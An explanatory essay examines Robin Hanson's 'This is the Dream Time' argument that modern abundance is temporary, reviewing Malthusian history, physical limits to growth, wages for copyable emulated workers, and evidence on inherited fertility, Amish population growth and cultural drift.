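# Robin Hanson's "This is the Dream Time" and the claim that abundance is temporary

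## What the 2009 essay says

In September 2009, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, published a short essay, *This is the Dream Time*, on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Hanson argues that the wealth of the present era is temporary. Our distant ancestors lived on little more than they needed to survive and replace themselves. Most people today live on several times that, but Hanson expects our distant descendants to be mostly poor again. He also argues that wealth has made people in our era unusually prone to acting on false beliefs and on values that lead them to have few descendants. He calls the era the "dreamtime", after the English word for an Australian Aboriginal idea of a time whose events set the values and laws of the society that came after.

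### Income, births and growth

The forecast of poverty draws on a theory of population that goes back to Thomas Malthus's *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798). An economy is in the Malthusian condition when population grows whenever income exceeds subsistence, and this growth pushes income back down. Subsistence is the income at which people can support just enough surviving children to replace themselves. For example, suppose 100 people on an island harvest 1,000 sacks of grain a year, and subsistence is 10 sacks per person. The population holds steady until a better plough raises the harvest to 1,500 sacks. Each person now has 15, more children survive, and the population grows by an average of 1 percent a year. If the extra people add nothing to the harvest, the population reaches 150 after about 41 years, and each person is back to 10 sacks. In practice, extra workers add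 something, though less and less as they crowd the same land, so the return to subsistence takes longer and the final population is larger.

Subsistence in this sense means the income at which the population is stable, which can be well above what a person needs to survive. The economic historian Gregory Clark illustrates this with English wages in *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy*, a draft chapter of his book *A Farewell to Alms*. England's population was stable around 1400 and again around 1650, so by definition income was at subsistence both times. Yet a farm labourer's daily wage was worth about eighteen pounds of wheat in 1400 and nine in 1650, and two pounds a day would have kept him alive and fit for work. The population stops growing at a higher income where custom holds births down or disease keeps deaths up.

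Rich countries escaped this condition because output began to grow much faster than population, and then births fell. The fall in births per woman, which has accompanied rising wealth since the nineteenth century, is called the demographic transition. Deaths decline first while births stay high, so the population at first grows very fast. Malthus was writing in Britain just as that phase began. The ancient historian Bret Devereaux notes in *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* that the transition has since happened in basically every society that has grown richer and better educated, often faster in those where it began later. He adds that forecasters expect world population to peak later this century at around 10.5 billion.

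Hanson fits both changes into a longer history of three eras, each with its own steady rate of growth. In an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he starts from about 10,000 protohumans two million years ago and ends the foraging era with about 4 million people. That is a factor of 400, or between eight and nine doublings, which works out at one every quarter of a million years or so. Farmers doubled their numbers about every 900 years. The industrial economy doubles about every 15. (Hanson rounds the middle figure up to a millennium in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, where he also suggests that a fourth era, with an economy doubling every month or faster, could begin within roughly a century. The dreamtime argument looks past any such era, to a horizon of up to a million years.)

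These figures cannot show that output and population grew together until industry arrived, or that income per head therefore stood still. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, explains that the economist Brad De Long built the early output series from population estimates, using the premise that consumption per head had long been roughly constant. Evidence for flat income has to come from other sources.

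### How poor people were before 1800

Some of the evidence comes from population figures. Women can bear twelve or more children, but Clark calculates that the growth of world population from perhaps 100,000 in 130,000 BC to 770 million in 1800 implies that an average of only 2.005 children per woman survived to adulthood. In Western Europe between 1300 and 1800, the average ranged from 1.93 in Iceland to 2.095 in Norway. The Malthusian mechanism would explain why population growth stayed within such narrow limits.

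England after the Black Death provides more direct evidence. *When Did Growth Begin* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) reconstructs English productivity from records of wages and population. Between 1300 and 1450, plagues halved the population and real wages rose substantially. The population then recovered, wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. This is the same pattern as on the island with the plough, but in England the adjustment was very slow. A doubling of real income added only 3 to 6 percentage points to population growth per decade, and half of a plague's effect on population remained more than a century later. On these estimates, a few centuries of modest productivity growth could hold wages at several times their level in other periods.

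Historians who dislike the Malthusian picture focus on this slack. *The Malthus delusion* (Persson 2008), a hostile review of Clark's book, cites estimates that put average income in the Roman empire at more than twice a bare minimum of 400 dollars a year (in 1990 prices), and English income in 1688 at about three and a half times that minimum. Persson is measuring against biological need, though, and Clark's subsistence can lie well above that, so they could both be right about the numbers. The deeper disagreement concerns a model that Persson built with Peter Skott, which keeps Malthus's assumptions about births and diminishing returns but adds technical progress that is slow and never stops. Income then settles permanently above subsistence while the population keeps growing, because progress continually offsets the effect of crowding. This is a good objection to Clark but a weaker one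 to Hanson, who expects progress to dwindle, because in Persson's model the gap above subsistence closes when progress ends.

Devereaux grants that the logic is inescapable given Malthus's premises and endless time, but he denies that there has been enough time. Farming societies are young, their populations grew slowly, and a plague, an invasion or a new technique usually arrived before they reached any ceiling. In the meantime they had what he calls "headroom". He adds that wages measured in grain leave out much of what made one society more comfortable than another. Two peasants may both eat 3,000 calories a day, but one may have a terracotta roof, good pottery and water from an aqueduct, while the other lives in a thatched mud hut with no pottery.

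A similar dispute broke out in 2009 under *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, a post in which the computer scientist Wei Dai listed ways that humanity might escape Hanson's conclusion. One commenter saw little evidence that most past societies were near a Malthusian limit. In medieval Europe, the commenter argued, the population took centuries to regain Roman levels although land was plentiful and labour scarce, and in the High Middle Ages it roughly doubled while living standards rose. The commenter added that wages might have risen after the Black Death only because the same stock of coin was spread over fewer people. Another commenter replied that raiders had made the empty land unsafe to farm, and that the famine of 1315 to 1317 suggests Europe was already short of food. Instead of debating medieval Europe, Hanson wrote that income per head grew at very nearly zero over a million years, as Malthusian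 theory predicts, and asked what other theory his critic preferred.

Hanson is surely right that the long-run trend in income per head was flat. If income had doubled even once every 100,000 years, it would have grown a thousandfold in a million years. But a flat trend doesn't determine the level of income, which could have stayed well above subsistence for long periods like those Persson and Devereaux describe. In *Future Fertility*, a companion post from the same month, Hanson also makes the stronger claim that people stayed poor mainly through "selection for behavior giving maximum sustainable population levels". This is hard to reconcile with Clark's own evidence. Birth rates in pre-industrial England sometimes fell below 30 per thousand people a year, while the highest on record are 50 to 60. With more births, England would have had more people and lower wages. A forecast that runs to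 a million years depends little on how slowly the mechanism works, but a good deal on whether custom can hold births down for that long.

### Three premises and a conclusion

The essay compares our distant hunting ancestors, ourselves, and remote descendants who have spread across space and redesigned their own minds and bodies. In this comparison, behaviour is adaptive if it tends to leave more descendants or copies in the environment where it occurs, whether or not it is wise or good.

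| | Distant ancestors | People today | Distant descendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | near subsistence | mostly far above it | mostly near subsistence |
| Growth and discovery | slow | very fast | slow, with little of importance left to find |
| Society | scattered cultures in rare contact | one global economy and culture | scattered cultures in rare contact |
| Knowledge | little | much | nearly everything worth knowing |
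| Surroundings | vast wild nature | less of it | a vast space of people, wild nature mostly gone |
| Behaviour | usually adaptive | often not | adaptive again |

Like our descendants, we have a good deal of knowledge and some distance from the wilderness. In the other four rows, our ancestors and descendants are alike, and we differ from both.

The essay covers the return to poverty in a single paragraph. Hanson explains the reasoning, which has three premises, more fully in *Future Fertility*.

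1. The growth premise: in the long run the economy must double less than once a century. Hanson appeals here to the limited number of atoms in the galaxy.
2. The fertility premise: a substantial fraction of people will come to have a heritable inclination to double their number at least once a century. Heritable covers culture as well as genes, and Hanson points to groups such as the Hutterites, who already have large families in rich countries.
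3. The freedom premise: no authority will stop enough of those people from doing so.

Income per head must then fall, and it stops falling only at subsistence, because people cannot have children they cannot afford. If output doubles every 200 years and the fertile families, by then most of the population, double every 100, then after 200 years output has doubled, the population has quadrupled, and income per head has halved. In the discussion under *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, Hanson put today's average income at about 20 times subsistence and the median at 5 to 10 times. At that rate, the average would reach subsistence in under nine centuries.

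Hanson offers the claim as a best estimate, and it mostly concerns median income, so a rich minority could persist. It holds only if people can have children at close to the real cost of raising them. He allows that individual nations may restrict births for a time, and that our descendants may carry their designs in computer files instead of DNA. The economist Bryan Caplan, replying on the blog Econlib (2009), agreed with Hanson about "flesh-and-blood lives", as opposed to vivid simulations, but added caveats that he found heartening.

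### The era of consequential delusion

The other half of the essay, which gives it its title, is about how people think and behave while the wealth lasts. Hanson calls ours the era most ruled by consequential delusions, which he defines as "wildly false beliefs and non-adaptive values that matter". Our ancestors were far more ignorant than we are, but Hanson holds that their illusions rarely made them much worse off. He says our descendants may amuse themselves in virtual worlds full of delusion, but will know that those worlds are not real.

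Hanson gives seven causes. One is that knowledge has grown so fast, and overturned so much, that many people now think anything is possible and hardly any belief looks like a delusion. Another is wealth, because rich people can act on crazy beliefs and still live long, happy lives.

The remaining causes are habits of mind that Hanson thinks suited an older world. People deceive themselves about their motives in order to make a good impression. They believe they pay doctors to make their relatives well, when they are really showing that they care, and they believe they take up politics to help the nation, when they are really displaying character and loyalty. This self-deception suited ancestral life but does more harm in a world that keeps changing. Humans also seem to signal more in good times than in bad, and by ancestral standards the whole modern era is a good time. Few of a forager's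 physical goods would have lasted until the next hard season, but allies and a reputation would, so in times of plenty people put more into things like charity, medicine and patriotism.

Hanson then distinguishes a "near" mode of thought, for practical problems nearby, from a "far" mode, for abstract and distant ones. The far mode evolved largely for presenting a good image, so it tolerates attractive falsehoods, and modern people need it more because so much that affects them is far away. The next cause is drugs and art, which our ancestors encountered occasionally, around a campfire, where it was safe to drop one's guard. Today music and stories fill much of the day, and specialists have turned them into super-stimuli, which excite an instinct more strongly than anything in the environment where it evolved. The seventh cause is rhetoric. People respond to eloquence, drama and repetition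 as well as to logic, and today's writers and storytellers use these far more expertly than anyone in an ancestral tribe could. They tell audiences what the audiences, or the storytellers' patrons, want to hear.

Hanson argues all this from evolutionary psychology and offers no measurements. The buffer of wealth is the cause that links the essay's two halves, because poverty would remove it. Poverty alone would not remove the love of stories or the weakness for eloquence. Those would disappear only if selection changed human psychology over many generations, which Hanson expects.

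Suppose a couple who could afford to raise six children decide to have two. They know what children cost and that larger families would leave more descendants, but they want time for other things. They need not believe anything false. Yet the small modern family is the first thing that Hanson expects our descendants to shake their heads at. Judging from *Future Fertility*, he would answer that the mistake lies in the couple's instincts, which must be responding to modern plenty as if it were some ancient situation in which fewer children made sense, though he concedes that nobody understands this well. But such an instinct is mistaken only by the standard of leaving descendants, which the couple may not accept.

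The essay uses "delusion" for both errors and values that leave fewer descendants, and Hanson's examples include both. People who buy extra medicine that does not make them healthier, or schooling that does not make them more productive, are in error if they think they are buying health or productivity. Overconfidence and misreading one's own motives are also errors. Having a small family is a matter of values. So, for the most part, is the taste for super-stimuli, because a person can enjoy a song without believing anything untrue. Democracy is a mixed case. Hanson complains that it gives weight to the median voter's passing thoughts over the considered opinions of experts, which implies that voters are in error, but someone may favour democracy for the equal say it gives while knowing that voters' thoughts can be poor. Better information might correct the errors, but it would not change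 a couple's decision to have few children. Such decisions would become rare only through selection, as other people had larger families.

Hanson writes that our descendants will be "basically happy" even though they will be poor, but he gives no argument for this in the essay. The high wages of English labourers in 1400 offer less reassurance about this future than they seem to. In Clark's model, any rise in the birth rate at a given income lowers the income at which population settles, and selection for fertility raises that rate.

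Hanson thinks the dreamtime matters even though it is short. He argues that a closely connected and fast-changing world can make a few choices together that a scattered one could not, and he mentions global warming, "rampaging robots", nuclear weapons and bioterror. Our era's delusions may lead it to do something wonderful or horrible that permanently changes the options open to everyone after it. He imagines that our descendants will set their grand fiction in our time, and that the most dramatic of it will be tragedies about people who foresaw the long, slow, adaptive ages ahead, were horrified, and failed to prevent them.

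## Whether income can keep growing faster than population

Hanson has described two ways population could outgrow output and lower income per person. Economic growth could slow until population grows faster through ordinary births, as in his three-premise argument. Or people could learn to copy workers, and population could then grow faster than even a very fast-growing economy.

### How long growth can last

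In his September 2009 blog post *Limits To Growth*, Hanson argues that economic growth will slow. If the world economy doubled every 15 years, it would double 667 times in ten thousand years, multiplying output by about 10^200. Our galaxy contains about 10^70 atoms and holds most of the matter within a million light years. Since about ten billion people share today's output, each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10^140 people at today's standard of living, one person living 10^140 times as well, or some mixture.

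The difficulty arises long before year 10,000. After about 233 doublings, or 3,500 years, output would be 10^70 times what it is now, and each atom in the galaxy would have to support as much output as today's world economy. Slower growth only postpones this. An economy that doubled once a century would reach the same point in about 23,000 years, and in a million years it would grow by a factor of 10^3010.

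People also could not reach the whole galaxy in 3,500 years. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What is the upper limit of value?*, point out that because nothing travels faster than light, the matter within reach can grow at most with the cube of time. If output is proportional to matter and matter is evenly spread, then after about 400 years of expansion, even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light would need more than a century to double its output.

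Sandberg and Manheim also try extremely generous assumptions about output. They suppose that the entire mass of the Milky Way is converted into 4 × 10^40 people, who each produce 10^100 dollars' worth of goods a year for 100,000 years. The total would be a return of about 0.3 percent a year on the present value of everything humanity now produces, which is less than the 0.7 percent needed to double once a century.

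Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, popularised a similar calculation in *This Can't Go On*. After 8,200 years of 2 percent growth, the economy would need to fit several of today's world economies into each atom. One reader objected to counting atoms, because energy can also carry valuable information, as when a radio station broadcasts an opera. The Bekenstein bound limits how much information a region of space with a given amount of energy can hold, but the limit is enormous, at about 4 × 10^106 bits for the galaxy according to an estimate from the discussion.

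The computer scientist Nick Szabo had made a related suggestion in *Staving off cosmic Malthus* (2009). If engineers could turn the sun's protons and neutrons into photons, which may be impossible, the photons might store 10^97 bits, whereas the solar system has only about 10^57 atoms. Szabo concluded that this would only delay the limit, and the table shows how short such delays are.

| Ceiling on output | Years to reach it, doubling every 15 years | At 2 percent a year | Doubling every century |
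|---|---|---|---|
| One of today's economies per atom of the Earth (10^50) | 2,500 | 5,800 | 16,600 |
| One per atom of the galaxy (10^70) | 3,500 | 8,100 | 23,300 |
| One per bit the galaxy could store (4 × 10^106) | 5,300 | 12,400 | 35,400 |

### Whether matter limits value

Caplan rejected the whole approach, writing on Econlib (2009), "Economics is about value, not matter." He expected working virtual reality within a century and saw no reason why growth could not then continue forever inside simulations, with each person ruling a private utopia. The simulations would not need microscopic accuracy, so they might not need much computing power.

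Hanson responds by asking how much anyone could want such a life. Suppose the satisfaction of a person at subsistence rises with the square root of income, so that four times the income is twice as satisfying. This person would turn down a guaranteed twenty times subsistence, roughly today's world average, for a gamble that pays 10^140 times subsistence only if 69 ten-sided dice all come up 1. Hanson does not believe any experience is good enough for a human to take that gamble. He notes that films and video games already provide much of what virtual reality could.

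In Econlib's *Robin's Atoms* (2009), Caplan answered by imagining a universe with one person and one virtual reality machine, in which anything the person thinks of happens. He asked why we shouldn't say that this person's standard of living is infinitely higher than ours. Hanson responded that someone who really valued the machine infinitely more than ordinary life would give up half his income for any chance of using it, however small. This is a good answer for people with minds like ours, but Hanson concedes that someone might design creatures with stronger appetites, and he expects our descendants to redesign their own minds.

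Hanson had also once written that he knew of no law limiting economic value per atom. When Wei Dai pointed out that he seemed to have changed his mind, Hanson said he could not prove that future physics would set a limit, but could use today's physics to estimate one. The philosopher Toby Ord had already identified the weak point in such an estimate, in a comment on Hanson's post that a reader of *This Can't Go On* later quoted. Ord accepted that a region of space probably has finitely many distinguishable states, so if each state has a finite value, there must be a highest value. But that doesn't tell us how high it is, or how fast it rises with the size of the region. Ord added that some arrangements of matter might have infinite value.

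Sandberg and Manheim reply that any value that affects decisions has to be represented in a physical brain, and is therefore finite. But the limit could be enormous. They calculate that the matter and space within reach over 100,000 years could store 10^134 bits, enough to write down a number with 3 × 10^133 digits. If value could be as large as that number, 2 percent growth could continue for more than 10^135 years. They think it unlikely that anyone's idea of value consists of storing huge numbers, and they are surely right. So the dates in the table depend on a judgement about what people can enjoy, as well as on physics.

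Karnofsky's *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* makes that judgement explicit. It supposes that the best second of a person's life is worth as much as everything the world produces in a year, and that every atom in the galaxy becomes a person having a "perfect year" made up entirely of such seconds. Growth of 2 percent a year would require that much value after about 9,000 years, and 20 billion times as much after another 1,200. Karnofsky says that his argument was "never meant to be a mathematical proof". He also thinks that if people learned how to arrange matter for the greatest possible value, they would probably get close to the limit quickly rather than grow towards it at 2 percent a year for millennia.

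Another reader questioned whether dividing output by atoms means anything. Jeff Bezos's fortune, for example, comes to about $3 billion for each of his organs, which sounds absurd only if one forgets that the organs belong to him. The comparison weakens the picture of a tiny economy inside an atom, but the galaxy would still have to hold 10^70 economies like ours.

A more exotic escape would be to send surplus people into new universes, which some cosmologists think are forming all the time. Hanson replied that new universes could exist without there being any way to move 10^70 creatures into each of them, and that those who arrived might still live at subsistence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, argued that if entering a universe took few resources and settlers could use that universe's resources to make more universes, the returns could outpace population growth.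 Hanson accepted this but said that it assumes far more than the possibility of new universes.

Hanson's forecast could hold even if Caplan is right that measured value can grow forever. Families need food, energy and living space, or computers if they are software, and physics limits the supply of these however much people enjoy virtual worlds. A population that grows faster than this supply will run short.

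The calculations therefore give strong reason to expect material growth to end eventually, but no reason to expect it to end soon. Caplan noted on Econlib that "it has to stop sometime" was just as true when there were 10,000 people. Since then population and income have risen together, partly because more people have more ideas. Eden and Kuruc weigh this benefit against the strain on fixed resources in *The long run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*. But rapid growth is only a few centuries old, and it could end thousands of years before reaching any physical limit.

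### Workers who can be copied

Population could start growing faster than income much sooner if people learned to copy workers. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) supposes that engineers learn to model the small parts of a brain before they can write human-level artificial intelligence from scratch. They could then scan a person's brain and run it as software. Hanson called the result an upload, and later an em, short for emulation. Since each copy of an em would be a trained adult, the number of ems could grow as fast as factories could build computers for them, as long as someone was willing to pay.

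Hanson explains what would happen to wages through the case of an em who works as a contract lawyer.

1. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. If she has no strong feelings about having copies around, she agrees as long as the copy could earn enough for a life worth living.
2. While lawyers' wages are well above that minimum, the copy can borrow the price of its own computer and repay the loan out of its earnings. Nobody needs savings in order to multiply.
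3. Each copy adds to the supply of lawyers and pushes wages down. Ems who think this way go on copying until the wage is close to the lowest that any of them will accept. Even a few such ems are enough, provided there are too many of them to agree to keep wages up. Lawyers who want more lose their jobs.
4. In trades where no em has experience, lenders pay to train one and then copy it.
5. The ems who accept the lowest wages come to make up most of the population, and lenders seek out people like them because they are the likeliest to repay. Wages can then fall until any further drop in living standards would make ems worse at their work.

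Hanson later told Gizmodo that the wage would settle at the cost of renting and running the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job.

For example, suppose that human contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, while the hardware and power for an em lawyer cost $8,000 a year. Training the em costs $500,000, which lenders want back over ten years. Ignoring interest, that is $50,000 a year, or $50 for each of 1,000 copies. If bringing in a competitor costs another $950 a year per copy, the wage settles at $9,000, because lenders can profit by financing more copies until it falls that far. If hardware and power later halve in price, the wage drops to $5,000. An em could live on that, but a human lawyer in the same city probably could not.

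Economic growth does not have to slow for any of this to happen. If output doubled every year while factories doubled the number of ems every six months, output per em would halve each year. Total wealth would still grow very fast, and Hanson argued in 1994 that almost everyone could gain from it. Humans would lose their wages, but those who owned shares, land or a stake in loans to ems could stop working and get steadily richer.

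Hanson expanded the scenario into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), in which he predicts how ems will behave largely from how humans behave in similar situations. But he also says that employers will copy only a tiny, carefully chosen sample of humans. On Econlib (2016), Caplan asked why they wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. If they did, he argued, most of the book's detail would be roughly the opposite of the truth. This objection strengthens the wage argument, because such workers would accept lower wages, but it gives good reason to doubt Hanson's account of em life.

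The wage argument does not depend on brain emulation. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* applies similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence, which it defines as technology able to replace human workers in every task. If production also needs something scarce that cannot expand quickly, such as land, each additional worker adds less, and human wages could fall below the minimum that keeps a person alive, which is a stricter meaning of subsistence than Hanson's. But an AI system's earnings can go to its owner, so it need not have an income of its own. Whether this would be a world of mostly poor people, as Hanson predicts for ems, depends on whether the machines count as people.

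### What life at subsistence would contain

In a September 2009 reply on Econlib, Caplan argues that "subsistence" sounds worse than it is. People who can afford only two children could still have superb entertainment, art and science almost free, because these would keep getting cheaper relative to children. Suppose a couple earns 100 units, needs 20 to stay alive, and pays 40 to raise each child. They have nothing left over if they raise two children, but if they raise one they have 40 units left, enough for 4,000 films at a hundredth of a unit each. So Caplan describes our descendants as people who care much more about children than we do, and who could live differently if they chose.

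He adds that parents who worry about their children's wages can have fewer children and put the money saved into a trust that owns land and other assets whose value rises with population. Other families would increasingly outnumber their descendants, but the family would not have to die out. One reader replied that a poor majority would probably vote to share out the trust's wealth. Another noted that a family can keep its numbers steady while others multiply only if the total population keeps growing. Once that growth stops, some families can grow only if others shrink, and the family's survival depends on whether the law still protects its property.

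Caplan's argument is much weaker for ems. A couple at subsistence spend most of their income on children and can redirect some of it. An em's wage covers little beyond its own hardware, and lenders pay for the copies, so an em that declines to be copied saves nothing. Virtual luxury would be cheap, but leisure would be expensive because an em has to pay for its hardware even when it isn't working. In *The Age of Em*, most ems live and work in virtual reality and spend most of their time working. Most are temporary copies that end after a short task. An em that becomes too inflexible to support itself also faces deletion, according to Reason's review of the book, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*.

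Hanson expected competition to leave room for more than bare survival. In 1994 he predicted that it would eliminate only "frills" that use more resources than they return in long-run productivity, so rest and company would survive to the extent that they make people better workers. In a 2009 reply to Dai, he also expected people at subsistence to spend some of their income on impressing others, though nowhere near 99 percent.

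Hanson told Dai that he forecasts median income because theory predicts the median more clearly than the average. The two can differ widely. In a population of 100 where subsistence is 10 units, for example, 98 people might live on wages of 10 while the other two own all the capital and receive 1,010 each. Total income is then 3,000, so the average is 30, three times subsistence, but the median is 10. If income from capital doubles, the average rises to about 50 and the median stays at 10. Dai objected that if people care about the average, Hanson should forecast that, and pointed out that one person with half the world's income could preserve much of nature alone.

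Biological humans might be the owners in a world of ems. Caplan reported on Econlib that he and Hanson had come close to agreeing that the few humans who are not machines might keep a high standard of living, while most creatures recognisably descended from us live near subsistence. But the owners would have to keep their families small. In the example, if capital income stays at the original 2,020 units, it can support 202 people at subsistence. Two owners whose descendants double every century would reach that number in less than 700 years.

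## Whether the most fertile groups will take over

Physical limits may allow thousands of years of growth, but a fertile minority could become the majority in a few centuries. Suppose one person in a thousand belongs to a group that doubles every 25 years, while everyone else's numbers stay constant. After 100 years, the group is still under 2 percent of the population. It reaches 20 percent after 200 years, half after about 250, and 80 percent after 300.

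This assumes that all the children stay. Each generation, a group's size is multiplied by half the number of children per woman, times the share of children who stay and live as their parents did. (Early deaths are rare enough in rich countries to ignore.) If women have six children, the group triples each generation when everyone stays, grows by half when half stay, and doesn't grow when only a third stay.

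Hanson's fertility premise requires much slower growth than this, only one doubling per century. With 28 years between generations, a group would need about 2.4 children per woman if all the children stayed in the group, or 2.9 if 85 percent did.

### The Amish and other fertile groups

Hanson's examples in 2009 were the Hutterites, the Hmong and the Mormons. These now look like awkward choices because families in all three groups have been getting smaller. Hutterite women averaged about ten children in the middle of the twentieth century and have far fewer today. In recent posts, Hanson instead uses the Amish and the Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews.

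The Amish fit his argument much better. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that 421,200 of them live in North America, with an average of five or more children per family and at least 85 percent of children joining the church as adults. Steve Nolt, who directs the centre that compiles these figures, told the radio station WYSU (2024) that families have six to seven children, of whom nearly 90 percent join. Converts add little to this growth, since researchers at Penn State found only 154 outsiders who had joined in the past 70 or 80 years. The researchers also note that the Amish marry at around 21, which shortens the time between generations. With six children per family, 85 percent staying and 28 years between generations, the population would double about every 21 years. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2025* (2025) records growth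 at close to this rate, from 177,910 people in 2000 to 410,955 in 2025.

But the growth may be slowing. The early figures in the table come from *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, and the rest from Elizabethtown College.

| Period | Amish population | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 to 2013 | 5,000 to 280,000 | 16 years |
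| 2000 to 2017 | 177,910 to 318,390 | 20 years |
| 2017 to 2026 | 318,390 to 421,200 | 22 years |
| 2025 to 2026 | 410,955 to 421,200 | 28 years |

The last row compares two estimates only a year apart, so the slower growth it shows could be noise. Even if the slower rate is accurate, it would mostly delay the outcome. The Amish would need about 14 doublings to reach 8 billion, which would take 285 years at the traditional rate and 400 at the latest one. Growth would stop only if families shrank to about 2.4 children or if many more children left the community.

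Either could happen as the group gets bigger. The Amish often start new settlements to find affordable farmland, and a group of 400,000 can buy land from its neighbours, but a group of 400 million could not. A reader of *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, suggested that a much larger Amish population would change and split, and that its liberal branches might become the new majority. Nobody has seen an insular group keep its customs while growing a thousandfold and becoming the majority of its society.

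### Whether children inherit fertility

Selection for fertility could also work across a whole population, without an isolated sect, if people from large families tend to have large families themselves. Suppose one woman has no children, another has two and a third has four. They average two each, but four of the six children are the third woman's, so the average child comes from a family with 3.3 children. If children partly inherit their parents' tendency to have large or small families, the next generation will average more than two children each.

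*The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) adds this effect to the United Nations' population model. Heritability means the share of the variation in family size that comes from genetic differences. Studies of twins and families in countries that have been through the demographic transition mostly put it between 0.2 and 0.4. Among Danish twins, it rose from near zero before the transition to as much as 0.4 or 0.5 during it, perhaps because people with different genes responded differently to contraception and new ways of living. In a group of Danes born in 1968 and 1969, the 8.8 percent who had four or more siblings produced 15.1 percent of the group's births up to 1994.

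Collins and Page assume a heritability of 0.3 and family sizes that follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern produced by independent random events. The average child then always comes from a family with exactly one more child than the average woman has. Once a country has completed the transition, its birth rate therefore rises by 0.3 children per woman each generation, with no ceiling. In their model, women average 2.21 children worldwide by 2100 and 2.67 in North America. The world average is 1.82 in the model without heritability. World population reaches 12.4 billion with heritability and 11.3 billion without it.

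So far, birth rates have fallen instead. *The Demographic Dead End* (Institute for Family Studies, 2026) puts the American rate below 1.6 children per woman. Geruso and Spears, in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (2026), examine how many children women have over their lifetimes, because annual rates can dip when women delay having children. They find that where lifetime birth rates have fallen low, they have not rebounded. They also don't find that policies to encourage births change lifetime totals much, even when annual rates jump. Kearney and Levine, in *Is Low Fertility in High-Income Countries Here to Stay?* (2026), suggest that the cause is a broad shift in priorities, as people find more ways to lead a meaningful life without children. Such a shift can easily outweigh a rise of 0.3 children per generation.

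In a 2022 research note in the journal *Demography*, Arenberg et al. make two arguments against the more general claim that inherited fertility must eventually make a population grow.

The first is that the most fertile group may itself fall below replacement. They examined surveys from 48 countries that account for about 60 percent of the world's births. In all but two of these countries, women were having fewer children by age 30 than earlier generations had. They also divided Indian women into 16 groups by region, religion, education and urban or rural residence, and found that fertility was falling in every group. In the United States, religious women have more children than non-religious women, but lifetime births fell by about 20 percent in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s.

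The second is that too many children may leave the high-fertility group. In one of their examples, women in this group have 1.2 daughters each, and 80 percent of those daughters keep the group's ways. Other women have 0.33 daughters each, a quarter of whom join the high-fertility group. Mothers and daughters would resemble each other closely, and one group would be above replacement, yet the population would eventually shrink by a little over 1 percent per generation.

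That example depends heavily on how many daughters stay, though. If 85 percent stayed instead of 80, the fertile group would grow even without recruits, and eventually the whole population would grow too. Arenberg et al. accept that a group with enough children and few enough leavers could arise. The Amish already seem to be one, and Hanson's argument requires only that one such group lasts.

Selection can also work faster than people often assume. *Pathways of Density Dependence and Natural Selection in Modern Humans* (DeLong, 2024) describes an isolated pre-industrial population on the Île aux Coudres in Canada where, over roughly seven generations, selection favoured maturing about four years earlier. But women there had no modern contraception and few alternatives to motherhood. In a rich society, selection would have to act on the desire for children while the culture that shapes that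 desire keeps changing.

The evidence therefore points to low birth rates over the next few generations much more than to a quick recovery. We can infer little from it about the next thousand years, over which a persistent difference in fertility would matter enormously.

### Hanson's revision

Hanson now doubts that selection will soon reverse the fall in births. In *How Long Will Population Fall?*, he finds it suspicious that people expect selection to start working now, when it had no visible effect during the long declines of the Greek and Roman empires or the last few centuries of falling fertility. A coauthor of the heritability paper replied that the effect of inherited fertility accumulates, so anyone who predicts a long decline must explain how culture can keep counteracting it. One possible explanation, from Arenberg et al., is that the children of fertile parents keep adopting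 other people's ways of life.

Hanson's explanation is cultural drift, in which shared norms change and selection no longer keeps them adaptive. In September 2024, he said he had come close to this idea when he wrote the dreamtime essay in 2009. He had seen that our era has less cultural variety and weaker selection, but the subject of delusion had distracted him, and he had not noticed that norms were also changing faster. Because he was comparing three eras, he gave little thought to how things might get worse within ours, or to how hard and painful a return of selection could be.

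The argument depends on a distinction between behaviours that a person or firm can change alone and norms that a whole culture shares. A firm can try a new production method by itself, and others will copy it if it works, but a person cannot change marriage or schooling norms alone, because neighbours and the law enforce them. Selection can improve such norms only if there are many separate cultures, some of which flourish while others die out. Hanson compares these norms to the features that all members of a species must share to breed. In an interview with Ivan, *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he pointed out that more of today's life descends from fragmented habitats such as rainforests and coral reefs, which hold many small species, than from large uniform ones. He takes this as a sign that selection between species matters more than selection within them.

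He then compares the conditions for selection between cultures three centuries ago with those today.

| | Around 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures | one or two hundred national cultures, increasingly merged into a single elite culture |
| Selection | strong, through war, famine and disease | weak, mainly through differences in birth rates |
| Change in surroundings | population doubled about every thousand years | the economy doubles about every twenty |
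| Change in norms | slow, since people tried to live as their parents had | fast, with activists as heroes |

Hanson compares this to driving faster along a more winding road with a worse view. In *Our Big Oops*, he says low fertility is the most plausible sign of drift, and suggests that rising mental illness, drug addiction and overspending on education and medicine may be others.

Hanson expects the damage to spread from population to technology. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, he argues that the rate of innovation is roughly proportional to the size of the world economy, and that population may peak in about thirty years. If the economy then halved every 50 years, all later innovation would add up to only about 72 years' worth at the peak rate. The economist Charles Jones, whose growth models Hanson draws on, told Stanford GSB that better education could not make up for a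 vanishing population. In *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, Hanson adds that a shrinking economy would lose economies of scale, so people will probably never find the technical solutions they miss before the decline.

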